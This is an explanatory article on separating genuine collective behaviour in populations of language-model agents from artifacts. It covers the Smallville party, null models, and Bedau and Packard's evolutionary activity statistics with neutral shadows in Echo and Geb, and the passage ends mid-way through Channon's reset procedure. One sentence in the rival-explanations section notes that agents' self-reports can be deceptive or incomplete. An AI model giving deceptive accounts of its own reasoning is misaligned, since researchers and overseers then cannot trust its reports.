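# How to tell real collective behaviour in language-model agent populations from artifacts

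## Collective behaviour and its rival explanations

Collective behaviour is order that belongs to a group rather than to any single member, such as a word everyone uses for the same thing, a rule most people keep, or an opinion a crowd settles on. Researchers have recently looked for it in groups of programs that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They place anywhere from a handful to many thousands of these programs in a shared setting, let them exchange messages, and record what the group does. Some researchers have reported conventions, consensus, division of labour, and culture.

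Such reports are hard to interpret because language models learn from human writing, which is full of conventions, consensus, division of labour and culture. A group of models can therefore look organised even when its members have had no effect on one another. Here, an artifact is a result that looks collective but was produced by something other than the claimed interaction.

### Agents, harnesses and populations

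A language model reads a text, called the prompt, and returns a continuation. On its own, it keeps no record between calls. To turn it into an agent, a programmer wraps it in ordinary code. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. The harness builds the prompt, passes the model's answer to a tool or a simulated world, stores whatever the agent will need later, and calls the model again. A language-model agent is a program in which a model repeatedly reads a situation and chooses an action or a message. A population is a set of agents whose outputs can become one another's inputs.

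During a simulation the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, normally stay fixed. Only the text in front of each agent changes. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, write the loop as follows:

hᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ( eᵢ(t+1), dᵢ(t+1) ), where ( d₁(t+1), …, dₙ(t+1) ) = φₜ( h₁(t), …, hₙ(t) )

Here hᵢ is the internal state of agent i, eᵢ is what it observes of its surroundings, and dᵢ is the information that reaches it from other agents. The function φ turns the states of all the agents at one step into the messages each receives at the next. In practice the harness carries out φ by deciding which agents meet and what goes into each prompt. Other agents can affect agent i only through dᵢ or, more indirectly, by changing the surroundings that appear in eᵢ.

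### The party in Smallville

The best-known early example is *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which populated a small simulated town called Smallville with 25 agents. All of them ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which later models have long since overtaken. Simulating two days in the town took several real days and cost thousands of dollars.

One agent's words could reach another's prompt through the current conversation or through stored memories. The server wrote a sentence into each agent's memory for every agent or object within its visual range. When an agent had to act, the harness scored each stored sentence by how recently it had last been retrieved, how important the model had rated it from 1 to 10, and how closely it resembled the current situation. The harness rescaled the three scores to between 0 and 1, added them, and put the highest-ranking sentences into the prompt.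 During a conversation, it also included the dialogue so far. If one agent announced that it was running for mayor, the announcement appeared in the listener's prompt and then entered its memory, and hours later the harness could retrieve it for a conversation with another agent.

The researchers wrote a paragraph describing each agent in this town, including its occupation and the neighbours it knew. The harness split these paragraphs into initial memories, which it fed into later prompts. The researchers seeded one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, with the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February, and another, Maria Lopez, with a crush on a third, Klaus Mueller.

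News of the party spread among the agents. At the start, only the Isabella agent had the party in its memory. Two days later, 13 of the 25 agents said, when asked, that they knew about it. Knowledge of a second seeded fact, one agent's candidacy for mayor, spread from one agent to eight. The number of pairs in which both agents reported knowing each other rose from about 50 to about 222, out of 300 possible pairs. Five of the twelve invited agents attended the party. Three of the absentees cited other commitments, and four expressed interest but never added the party to their plans for the day.

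There is good evidence that news of the party spread between agents. For every agent that claimed to know about the party, Park and colleagues found in its memory the conversation where it had heard the news, so none had made up its answer. The cause of the agents' other behaviour is much less clear. Decorating the café and inviting a secret crush are what text about Valentine's Day would suggest anyway. The researchers also suspected that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had made the agents too cooperative. For example, the Isabella agent rarely refused proposals for its party, such as a Shakespeare reading and a networking event.

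Park and colleagues did run a controlled comparison, but it tested how believable individual interview answers were. A hundred human evaluators ranked answers from the full system, from three versions without access to parts of the memory, and from human crowdworkers. The full system came first, with a rating of 29.89 against 21.21 for the version with no memory at all. The comparison does not show what caused the party, because the reduced versions only answered questions at the end of the same two days and the town was never rerun with them.

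*Infected Smallville* (2025) reused the scenario and added a swine flu epidemic. In one run, the Isabella agent's plan still contained the same party at the same café and hour, but now included a meeting beforehand to decide whether to go ahead. The intention to hold the party came from the set-up, and the epidemic prompted the agent to reconsider it.

Later writers have read too much into the party. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, list it among behaviours that are "not pre-programmed", which is fair, since nobody scripted the invitations. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) goes further and cites Park and colleagues, along with later work, as having established "genuine emergent phenomena, not mere aggregations of individual responses". Establishing that would have required collecting the agents' individual responses and comparing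 them with the group's behaviour.

### Emergence, and why training does not rule it out

The literature on these populations calls an order emergent if it holds across the population and arises from local interactions without central direction. This modest sense of "emergence" comes from older simulations with simple, hand-coded agents. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) takes Schelling's model of segregation as the standard case. In that model, households move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and a mixed neighbourhood can end up segregated even though no household aims at that result. Schelling supplied the moving rule himself, but the segregation is still considered emergent because the definition covers how local behaviour produces global order, not where the local behaviour came from.

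Training can supply the local behaviour just as a programmer can. Suppose training has made a model agreeable, so that each agent tends to adopt the last name it heard for some object. A population of such agents may settle on a single name, which differs from run to run. Training makes the agents ready to agree, but the name they settle on depends on who talked to whom. Ferrarotti and colleagues call this "second-order emergence", in which collective behaviour results from interaction between agents whose individual tendencies already existed.

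Training may supply the outcome as well as the rule. Van Duijn and colleagues warn of a thin line between emergence and retrieval, and apply the warning to Project Sid, a simulation of up to 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft. Its agents became farmers, miners and guards and followed collectively adopted tax rules. Nobody scripted this, but the model's training text contains many descriptions of such roles. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) calls this the prior-leakage problem and avoids it by using agents with as little prior knowledge as possible, which communicate through a specially designed channel instead of human language. Researchers who want to study language models themselves can't do this. They have to measure the model prior, meaning what the model tends to say or do before it interacts with any other agent, and compare it with what happens when agents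 interact.

Ferrarotti and colleagues want to organise the field around this division, which they borrow from a long dispute in psychology over whether a person's character or the situation better explains behaviour. In their "interactionist" approach, the model prior corresponds to the person, and the prompt, the history and the other agents make up the situation. They ask for benchmarks that isolate the two contributions, causal experiments, measures of how information flows between agents, and a sociology of machines. Causal work is difficult because each agent's behaviour alters the conditions of the others, but in a simulation, unlike in a human society, a researcher can replay an interaction with one thing changed.

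They propose a research programme and report no experiments. They consider the objection that models with similar training will all converge on the same behaviour, leaving little collective behaviour to study. They reply that published simulations would not show such a range of conventions and polarised opinions if this convergence were unavoidable. The reply works only if interaction between agents produced that range, which is the point in dispute.

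### Six rival explanations

At least six things other than the interaction researchers have in mind can produce a result that looks collective. The short examples below are invented.

Training data is the first rival explanation to consider because it is always present. Suppose fifty agents discuss where to hold a meeting, and all choose Paris. Fifty copies of the same model might also have chosen Paris if each had been asked once, alone. Data leakage is a more specific form of this problem, in which the model's training data includes descriptions of the experiment it is taking part in. The best-known dispute over data leakage concerns the naming game.

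Prompt wording can also produce apparent collective behaviour, but less visibly. For example, a designer might tell every agent that it values harmony in the village, then report that the villagers developed a peaceful culture. The effect can also be less obvious than this. When Liu and colleagues added a dislike of inequality to agents playing a public-goods game, different wordings of the same idea could push the outcome in opposite directions, and moving the same sentence elsewhere in the agent's description could change its effect.

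The rules of the harness can also produce what looks like collective behaviour. Suppose a simulated message board shows each agent only the three most popular posts, and within a day the population talks about only three topics. The ranking rule caused the narrowing, and a board that showed random posts might have kept thirty topics alive. For this reason, *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026), which treats language-model collectives as a new kind of artificial life, requires that an emergent result persist when incidental details of the implementation change.

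Wherever people can reach the agents, a human operator can cause what looks like collective behaviour. For example, a hundred agents on a public forum might begin to praise the same obscure currency on the same afternoon, sixty of them because the one person who runs them told them to that morning.

Agents can appear to act collectively by chance, without an operator steering them. If twenty agents each pick one of two equally good signs at random, fifteen or more will pick the same one in about 4 per cent of runs. A team that runs the experiment thirty times will probably see this at least once, and a team that runs it only once may see it by luck. Adding agents does not solve the problem, because agents that have talked are no longer independent of one another. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, conclude that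 an interacting population counts as one observation, however many members it has. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of separate runs, which is often small. With three runs on each side of a comparison, the exact two-sided test they use cannot give a p-value below 0.10.

Finally, the observer may read order into the logs that isn't there. For example, a researcher might search ten thousand messages for signs of religion, find eleven in which an agent prays for rain, and report a cult. A search for signs of some other institution might have found just as much evidence. This mistake is easier to make with logs in plain English than with columns of numbers. Asking the agents to explain themselves doesn't solve the problem because, as Najarro and colleagues point out, their self-reports can be deceptive or incomplete.

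### Null models

A pattern alone is not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct, and even a close match with human behaviour helps little. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), populations of agents reproduced the overall course of cooperation in human groups, but the individual agents varied less than people and followed different rules when responding to their neighbours' choices.

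A null model is a version of the system that lacks only the claimed cause. It serves as the control, as in any controlled experiment, but removing the cause without changing anything else is hard. If the pattern still appears in the null model, the claimed cause was not necessary for it. If the pattern disappears or shrinks, and does so over enough separate runs, the difference measures how much the cause contributed.

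Zheng and colleagues show how much the choice of null model can matter. They made groups of eight identical agents, gave each half of a group a different private briefing on a budget question, and let the agents talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after, each agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. They measured drift as the sum of the absolute changes in an agent's five trait scores. In one null model, the agents had the same briefings but did not talk. These agents also wrote nothing and accumulated no history, so the team added a second null model in which each agent wrote privately, with no partner but the same number of model calls.

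| What the agents did between questionnaires | Mean drift, community grant | Mean drift, workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Read the briefing only | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Read the briefing and wrote alone | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Read the briefing and talked in pairs | 1.680 | 1.625 |

Conversation raised drift by about 0.92 and 0.91 points compared with silence, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.0008 and 0.0039). Compared with solitary writing, the differences fell to 0.23 and 0.20, and neither was statistically significant. Roughly three quarters of the apparent effect of conversation therefore also appeared in agents that had no one to talk to. A modest social effect could easily have gone undetected, since each scenario had only eight conversing populations and five solitary ones. Conversation clearly affected the wording of the agents' stated beliefs, because that wording converged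 within groups that talked but not among agents that wrote alone.

Each null model rules out only the cause it removes. Liu and colleagues compared simulations that differed in a single behavioural rule, with the model, the agents' descriptions and the schedule of meetings held fixed. In one of their simulated worlds, generosity was supposed to cascade from agent to agent. Adding a rule changed how much the agents gave, but some of the change appeared in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners gave. Contagion could not have caused that early change, so the comparison isolated the effect of the rule but not the effect of contagion.

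Two null models are easy to confuse, one without interaction and one without selection. Imagine that after fifty rounds four fifths of a population's messages contain the phrase "steady hands". An isolated baseline, with the same agents and prompts but no influence from others, tests whether the phrase becomes common without interaction. If isolated agents hardly ever write it, the interacting agents must have picked it up from one another. They may still have had no preference for it, since random copying will often make some phrase common. To test for a preference, a researcher keeps the copying and removes the selection, so that a phrase's chance of being copied depends only on how common it already is. The neutral shadows of artificial-life research apply the same idea to births and deaths. "Steady hands" could be more common than in the isolated baseline but no more common than random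 copying would make it, in which case it would have spread without any advantage over the phrases it displaced.

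## Echo and the fossil record: novelty measured against random selection

Researchers in artificial life build simple worlds in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. By the early 1990s, some of them described their systems as open-ended, meaning that the systems kept producing new adaptive forms. Such claims were hard to check because any system with mutation constantly produces new forms, most of them useless. Mark Bedau, a philosopher, and Norman Packard, a physicist, looked for a measurement that would separate useful novelty from mere change.

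In *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, Bedau and Packard (1992) attached counters to the genes of simulated bugs that searched for food on a 128-by-128 grid. Each bug's genes were a table of 1,024 rules, one for every pattern of food it could sense nearby, and each rule gave a direction and a distance to move. Whenever a bug used a rule, that rule's counter went up by one. Offspring inherited the counters along with the rules, but a mutation reset the changed rule's counter to zero. Moving used up food, so a rule that a lineage kept using for many generations had presumably brought in at least as much food as it used.

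Most new rules disappeared after a few uses. Groups of useful ones built up high counts and appeared as rising bands on a plot of usage against time. Bedau and Packard called these bands activity waves. To measure how often new waves arose, they needed a minimum usage count. From the plot, they chose 75, which was above the point where most useless rules had died out, and argued that the exact figure mattered little as long as it was high enough. But a useless rule can also reach 75 by luck, and the plot alone can't show how often that happens.

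### Counting persistence

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, put the measure into a form that fits many kinds of system. They start from components, the units whose persistence they count. In a simulation, a component might be a gene or a genotype, which is an agent's complete set of genes. In the fossil record, it might be a taxonomic family, the level of classification above the genus. Each component i has an activity counter aᵢ, which goes up by one at every time step in which the component exists:

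aᵢ(t) = Σ Δᵢ(k), summed over all k ≤ t, where Δᵢ(k) = 1 if component i exists at time k, and 0 otherwise

Under this rule, a component's activity is its age. A genotype ages as long as at least one agent carries it, and drops out of the statistics when the last carrier dies. Four quantities are calculated from the counters.

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Diversity | D(t) = the number of components present at time t |
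| Total activity | A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), summed over the components present |
| Mean activity | Ā(t) = A(t) / D(t) |
| New activity | Aₙₑw(t) = (1 / D(t)) × Σ aᵢ(t), summed only over components with a₀ ≤ aᵢ(t) ≤ a₁ |

The limits a₀ and a₁ mark out a narrow window of the lowest activity values that can count as evidence that a component is useful. Components pass through this window as they age, so new activity is positive whenever some component has just lasted long enough to provide that evidence.

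Suppose a system has three components, A, B and C, and is observed in five snapshots. A is present in all five, B in only the first two, and C in the last three.

| Snapshot | Activity of A | Activity of B | Activity of C | D | Total activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
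| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

At snapshot 5, A, B and C have activities of 5, 0 and 3, so diversity is 2, total activity is 8 and mean activity is 4. Suppose the window contains only the value 3. A's activity reaches 3 at snapshot 3, and C's does at snapshot 5. New activity is 3/2 = 1.5 at those two snapshots and zero at the others. B adds nothing because it goes extinct before its activity reaches 3.

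Mean activity doubles between snapshots 3 and 5 only because A and C get older. Two useless components that happened to survive would have given the same figures. To treat age as a sign of merit, a researcher has to know how old components get when merit has no effect on survival.

### Holland's Echo

Bedau and colleagues tested their statistics on Echo, a simulated ecosystem designed by the computer scientist John Holland. *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System?* (Smith and Bedau, 2000) reports that the physicist Murray Gell-Mann had asked Holland for a model of how natural selection creates complex structures. In Echo, letters represent resources, and each site in the world receives a fixed supply of them at every step. An agent consists of a chromosome, written in these letters, and a reservoir of spare letters. It reproduces when the reservoir holds enough letters to copy the chromosome.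 A metabolic tax periodically takes letters from each agent, and an agent with too few to cover it dies.

An agent's chromosome contains tags, which other agents can read, and conditions, which they cannot. When two agents meet, the program compares each agent's conditions with the other's tags to decide whether they fight, trade or mate. In Holland's own illustration, ants attacked the flies that preyed on caterpillars, and the caterpillars supplied the ants with a resource they needed. Echo has no formula for scoring an agent's fitness. An agent's success depends on which other agents are around, and they evolve too, so Echo seemed a promising place to look for adaptation that never stops.

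### Building the shadow

To find out how long genotypes last without merit, Bedau and colleagues gave every Echo run a neutral shadow. This is a second population whose members have nothing but a genotype and the times of their birth, reproductions and death. They have no location, eat nothing and never meet. The shadow runs as follows:

1. When an agent is born in Echo, the program picks a parent at random from the shadow population, with an equal chance for every member, and adds a child.
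2. The child inherits its parent's genotype unless a mutation gives it a new, unique one. Mutations occur at the same rate as in Echo.
3. When an agent dies in Echo, the program picks a member of the shadow population at random and removes it.

Births and deaths in Echo trigger births and deaths in the shadow, but the shadow never affects Echo. Suppose 40 of the shadow's 100 members carry the same genotype. The next child has a 40 per cent chance of having one of them as its parent, and the next death has the same chance of removing one of them. The genotype may spread or vanish, but only by chance. In Echo itself, agents with a good genotype die less often than others or leave more offspring.

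The shadow therefore keeps the size of the population, the bursts of births and deaths, and the supply of mutations. Adaptation in Echo still influences all of these. If fighting kills half of Echo's agents, half the shadow population dies at the same time. But deaths in the shadow are random with respect to genotype, so a long-lived genotype there can't have lasted because of any advantage. Over a long run, the two populations' mixes of genotypes can also become very different, so some later researchers reset the shadow at intervals.

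The shadow also gave the team a better way to choose a threshold. For each run, they counted how often every activity value occurred in Echo and in its shadow, and divided both counts by their combined total. Low values were more common in the shadow and high values more common in Echo, where selection removed poor genotypes early and preserved good ones. The two curves crossed in between, at an activity of about 210,000 steps in the run the team published in most detail. For that run, they set the window for new activity from 170,000 to 250,000, extending it on each side by 5 per cent of the distance from the crossing to the highest activity in either population. In another, much shorter run, with settings that left little for selection to act on, the window ran from only 6,400 to 6,800, so no single threshold chosen by eye could have suited both runs.

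An activity value at the crossing is as likely to have come from the shadow as from Echo, so reaching it is little evidence that any one genotype is adaptive. The team therefore also calculated new and mean activity for the shadow, subtracted them from Echo's figures, and treated only the remainder as adaptive. If the shadow's figure equalled or exceeded Echo's, they set Echo's adaptive activity to zero.

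### Three classes of evolution

Bedau and colleagues sort long-term behaviour into three classes, using activity figures corrected by a shadow where one is needed.

| Class | Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2 | Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3 | Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

In class 3, total activity grows without limit because the number of components keeps rising, even though the average component gets no older. Formally, a quantity is unbounded only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, tends to a limit above zero. It must therefore grow at least in proportion to time, so a diversity that rose forever as the square root of time would count as bounded. Because runs are finite, in practice researchers assign a class by judging the trend on a graph.

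The team varied three of Echo's settings across the whole range in which populations could survive: the mutation rate, the probability that agents interact, and the metabolic tax. With almost no mutation, a single genotype filled the world nearly all the time. Its age rose by one at every step, so the uncorrected mean activity climbed steadily, which looked like permanent adaptive success. The lone genotype in the shadow aged just as fast, so the corrected figure was zero. With a mutation rate near one, nearly every child had a new genotype, and no genotype could spread however good it was. Both extremes belong to class 1, as do runs in which interaction and tax were both very low, whatever the mutation rate.

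Echo reached class 2 with mutation rates between 0.0001 and 0.1, interaction probabilities between 0.5 and 1, and a tax between 0.15 and 0.4. At these settings, new and mean activity were both clearly higher in Echo than in its shadow. No setting produced class 3. Standish reports in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* that the mutation rate also determines the class in Ecolab, a mathematical model of an evolving ecology. Standish numbers the classes differently, however, and puts the biosphere in class 4.

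Echo failed to reach class 3 partly because of how Holland built it. A world can't contain more genotypes than agents, and a fixed supply of resources limits the number of agents. In the runs that Smith and Bedau studied, the population stayed below about 100. Diversity could hardly have grown without limit under these conditions, even if selection had kept producing new adaptations. Total activity could also have become unbounded if mean activity had kept growing while diversity stayed level, but Bedau and colleagues had never observed this in any system after correcting its activity data with a neutral model.

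### What Echo's genotypes were good at

The shadow comparison shows that selection preserved some of Echo's genotypes, but it doesn't show why they succeeded. To find out why, Smith and Bedau read the chromosomes from runs of 100,000 steps, using a later version of Echo and settings similar to those that had produced class 2. For most of every run they analysed, the population was a group of nearly identical agents that all traded the same resource. Each successful newcomer usually had one more copy of that resource's letter in its chromosome.

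In one run, for instance, a mutation changed an agent's defence tag from d to a. Agents in that population never fought, so the tag was useless for defence. But a was the resource they all traded, and the mutation raised the number of a's in the chromosome from four to five. Fewer than 2,000 steps later, the new genotype had taken over the population.

Smith and Bedau attribute the advantage to the danger of reproducing. An agent with five copies of the traded letter needs ten in its reservoir before it can reproduce. Afterwards the parent has three left and the child has two, and either will die if the tax falls due before its reserve reaches five. Agents with more copies reproduce less often, so they face this danger less often. Smith and Bedau estimate that an average agent with five copies reproduced once in 412 steps, and one with six copies once in 1,632. They could not fully explain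 how a genotype with six copies gets started among agents with five, where it seems to be at a disadvantage.

Holland's ants, caterpillars and flies never appeared. Higher mutation rates produced more genotypes but no real variety of behaviour. Apart from the trading, the main events were short outbreaks of fighting, which destroyed the trading population and ended when a genotype arose that could avoid combat. Class 2 is an accurate label for such a run, since selection kept some genotypes alive longer than chance would have. Readers who take "adaptive novelty" to mean new ways of living would find little of it here.

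### The fossil record

Bedau and colleagues used the fossil record as a comparison because life has plainly kept producing new forms. Their data came from two catalogues of when families first and last appear. Michael Benton's covers 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life, and Jack Sepkoski's covers 3,358 families of marine animals. The analysis starts with the Cambrian explosion because earlier fossils are scarce, and it counts families instead of species because the data on families are much more complete. A family's activity is its age in millions of years.

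In both catalogues, diversity rose over the long term despite the mass extinctions, new activity stayed positive, and mean activity remained bounded. The team placed the biosphere in class 3 and suspected that no existing artificial system belonged there. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1998) found the same contrast with two artificial systems, each checked against a neutral version. Total activity rose over time in the fossil record but in neither artificial system.

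The comparison between Echo and the fossils is uneven because the fossil record had no random-selection shadow. The team argued that it didn't need one, because a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving a fossil, so any family in the record must already be well adapted. They therefore placed the window for new activity at the very bottom of the scale. This argument assumes that families last because they are well adapted, which is what a shadow is used to test. A family might also last long enough to leave fossils because it was widespread, had hard shells or was lucky.

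A shadow would also have been of limited use for testing the most important trend, the rise in diversity that puts the biosphere in class 3. Suppose a researcher copied the dates at which families appeared and disappeared, but chose at random which family disappeared each time. The number of families would rise and fall exactly as in the real record, because it depends only on the dates. Comparing the record with this shadow could show whether some families lasted longer than chance would allow, but not whether adaptation caused the rise in diversity.

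Bedau and colleagues acknowledge a bias that palaeontologists call the pull of the present. More fossils survive from recent periods than from older ones, so diversity would appear to rise towards the present even if the number of families had stayed constant. They left measuring its share of the trend to later work. Bedau and colleagues' definition of class 3 requires a reliable rate of growth, which cannot be obtained from these catalogues, although few people doubt that life has diversified since the Cambrian.

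### Choosing components in advance

Every figure in this method depends on what the researcher counts. Bedau and Packard had already described how a poor choice can mislead. Counters on single genes may miss the spread of useful new combinations of old genes, because each gene stays as common as before. Counters may also register a great deal of activity while the organisms stay the same, if they are placed on DNA that has no function.

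Bedau and colleagues add a harder case, which they call the emergence problem. Researchers have to define the components before measuring anything, so the statistics do not directly register a new kind of component. Someone counting single-cell genotypes, for example, would have no category for the first multicellular organism. Bedau and colleagues argue that a major innovation at one level usually leaves traces at others, as the origin of multicellular life would have shown up as a burst of new cell types. They found no such burst in Echo and concluded that no higher level of organisation was forming there.

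Smith and Bedau's reading of the chromosomes supports this conclusion, but also shows how much the choice of component matters. Two Echo genotypes that differ by one letter count as two components even if they behave identically. If the researchers had counted behaviours instead, they would have found very little new in the same runs. Researchers studying a population of language-model agents would face a similar choice between words, phrases, ideas and whole documents, and a reworded sentence could count as an innovation or a copy depending on that choice.

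### A neutral model for any system

Each new system needs its own shadow, which takes work to build and study. The results are also hard to compare, because each shadow follows the population size and the pace of births and deaths in its own system. Two systems may score differently partly because their shadows differ.

A single system can have more than one neutral version. In *The Ecology of Echo*, Hraber, Jones and Forrest had built another one for Echo, in which tosses of a biased coin decided whether two agents fought, traded or mated, and the rest of the program was unchanged. They used it to study how the number of species increases with area. In nature, this roughly follows S = cAᶻ, where S is the number of species, A is the area and z is usually about 0.25. After 10,000 steps, z was 0.93 in Echo and 0.70 in the neutral version.

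The difference shows that matching tags to conditions affected the result. But the matching was not necessary for the basic pattern, because the number of species also rose clearly with area in the neutral version, which came closer to the natural value. The coin tosses also did not remove all selection. Genes still determined which resources an agent could collect, so an agent could starve because of its genes, which can't happen in the shadow that Bedau and colleagues built.

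*A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity* (Rechtsteiner and Bedau, 1999) proposed a single neutral model that could stand in for many shadows. It needs only five numbers: the population size N, the number r of individuals replaced by children at each step, the number l of positions in the genotype, the number of possible variants at each position, and the probability m that a position mutates at birth. The chance that a child has at least one mutation is 1 − (1 − m)ˡ. At each step, the program picks r parents at random, copies them with mutations, and replaces r randomly chosen individuals with the children.

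They tested the model on two worlds with a simpler kind of Packard's bugs. In one, food lay along a single line, and the bugs had to stay on it and keep in step with one another. In the other, food filled a square block, which allowed several strategies. For each world, they compared the real bugs, a tailor-made shadow and the generic model, with N and r set to the averages from the real runs. They did at least ten runs at each mutation rate.

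The generic model closely matched the tailor-made shadows in both diversity and activity. In all the neutral populations, activity was roughly inversely proportional to the mutation rate. When mutations are rare, a neutral genotype lasts until another replaces it by chance, and doubling the mutation rate halves the wait for a replacement to arise. In runs long enough to measure activity, it was much higher among the real bugs than in the neutral populations, and it fell more steeply as the mutation rate increased.

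Their companion paper, *A Generic Neutral Model for Measuring Excess Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, expresses the comparison as a ratio:

excess activity = (observed mean activity − neutral mean activity) / neutral mean activity

If genotypes in the real system are on average ten times as old as in the neutral model, excess activity is 9. Because excess activity is a ratio, researchers can use it to compare systems that run on different time scales. It measures how much longer genotypes persist than they would by chance, not how well adapted they are.

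In Rechtsteiner and Bedau's line world, excess activity rose sharply when nearly every child carried a mutation. Most children had lost the rule that kept them on the food and soon died, so the founders, which had no maximum lifespan, met little competition and lived on. Rechtsteiner and Bedau see this as a real adaptive advantage for the founders, and therefore as confirmation that the measure works. But the founders' genotypes had been there from the start, and evolution was adding almost nothing to them. A population that has stopped innovating can therefore score high on excess activity, which is why the original method measures new activity separately.

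The generic model is also less precise than a tailor-made shadow, because it holds population size and reproduction rate constant while the shadow tracks their changes. In one run of five million steps, their results differed for roughly the first 500,000, mainly because the real population was still fluctuating. A tailor-made shadow therefore remains the safer comparison for a population that grows or crashes. The generic model also assumes genotypes of fixed length, so it can't closely match systems such as Tierra, in which self-copying programs can grow or shrink. Rechtsteiner and Bedau described their test as preliminary, and it covered only two worlds with the same kind of bug.

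## Geb and the Tree of Life Simulation: a stricter test

In 1998, Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system belonged in class 3, where adaptive activity grows without limit. Three years later, Channon reported in *Passing the ALife test* that Geb, a simulated world of agents that kill and mate with one another, belonged in that class. But Channon also found two weaknesses in the test Geb had passed, and considered them serious enough to leave the result in doubt.

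### Geb's first result

Geb's world is a grid of 20 by 20 squares whose opposite edges join. Each square holds at most one agent, so the population can't exceed 400. Agents need no food and pay no tax. An agent can try to mate with or kill the agent in front of it, turn either way, or move forward. It dies only when another agent kills it or a newborn takes its square. A small neural network controls each agent and takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. The genome is a string of bits that encodes rules for growing the network. Each rule specifies which kind of node it applies to, which nodes replace that node, and how to link them.

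*Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) describes the early stages of evolution. In every run, the agents of the first dominant species moved in tight circles while trying to kill and mate at the same time. Signals from their neighbours kept their networks active. Other agents then evolved that could turn to face members of this species and attack them. After that, most networks were too complicated to interpret, so Channon needed statistics to find out whether anything new was still evolving.

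Bedau and colleagues counted whole genotypes in Echo. This would not have worked in Geb, where genomes vary in length and many mutations make no difference to the agent. Channon instead counted only the growth rules that an agent would use. Even among these rules, a mutation often changed the description of the replacement nodes without changing how the agent behaved, which made a useful rule seem to go extinct. Channon therefore ignored that description and treated two rules as the same component if they applied to the same kind of node and made the same links.

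The number of such components could not grow without limit, because a network had at most 20 nodes and a population of 400 agents could support only a couple of species. Geb could therefore reach class 3 only if the mean activity of its components kept growing, which Bedau and colleagues had never observed.

As in Echo, the shadow copied the timing of births and deaths. Its members had real genomes, which the program combined and mutated at the same rates as in Geb, but the program chose both parents at random. Every 1,000 time steps, Channon recorded which components were present and ignored any that had been absent from the previous snapshot. Of the 20 runs, the one Channon presented as typical lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births.

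In that run, total and mean activity rose much faster in Geb than in the shadow. The highest activities reached the millions in Geb but only about 400,000 in the shadow. To measure new activity, Channon first found where the two distributions crossed, at about 142,000. But values that high were common in the shadow by the end of the run, so Channon used a higher window, from 280,000 to 320,000. In the last million steps, less than 3.5 per cent of the shadow's activity values were above the bottom of this window, while about 27 per cent of Geb's were above the top. New activity was positive in Geb and showed only occasional blips in the shadow, so Geb's evolution counted as unbounded under the test.

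Three of the 20 runs went differently. Two populations effectively died out, and in the third the only surviving species stopped reproducing. Channon blamed the small size of the world. When a few agents from any of the other runs entered the third population, they quickly displaced the failing species.

Channon called Geb the first autonomous artificial system to pass. Maley had already claimed unbounded activity for some toy models in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, but Channon rejected this claim because one model had less new activity than its shadow, another had lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley had followed both only during their initial growth. Maley was also unimpressed by the models, and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics measured.

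### Two objections to the test

Channon's main objection was that the shadow drifts away from the run it is supposed to mirror. After millions of steps of random selection, its components are very different from Geb's. Geb's components have probably become similar to one another, so a mutation in one is more likely to produce another successful component than a mutation in the shadow is. The difference in activity between the two populations may then partly reflect their different histories, and it no longer measures what random selection would do to Geb's own population.

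The other objection was that a single permanent component can make the mean activity grow forever. Suppose a system has ten components, one permanent and nine that are replaced before they are 10 snapshots old. The permanent component alone brings the mean to at least 100 after 1,000 snapshots and at least 200 after 2,000, while the median stays below 10. Channon argued that the test should use the median because it describes a typical component.

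In Geb, median activity rose without apparent limit, but so did the shadow's. In 2001, Channon judged that the difference between them looked bounded, which would have removed Geb from class 3. In 2006, Channon re-examined the same run and found the difference too unclear to classify. Channon trusted neither judgement because both depended on a shadow that had drifted.

### Resetting the shadow

To repair the test, Channon restarted the shadow from Geb's current population after every snapshot and made the subtraction separately for each component. The procedure has four steps:

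1. Run Geb and the shadow side by side for 1,000 time steps.
2. Record which components are present in each.
3. Add one to a component's adjusted activity if it is present only in Geb, and subtract one if it is present only in the shadow. If it is present in both or neither, leave the figure alone.
4. Replace the shadow population with a copy of Geb's, and repeat.

In symbols, the adjusted activity of component i is

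aᵢ(t) = Σ [Rᵢ(k) − Sᵢ(k)], summed over all k ≤ t

where Rᵢ(k) is 1 if the component is present in the real run at snapshot k and 0 otherwise, and Sᵢ(k) is the same for the shadow. The adjusted activity counts as zero whenever the component is absent from the real run.

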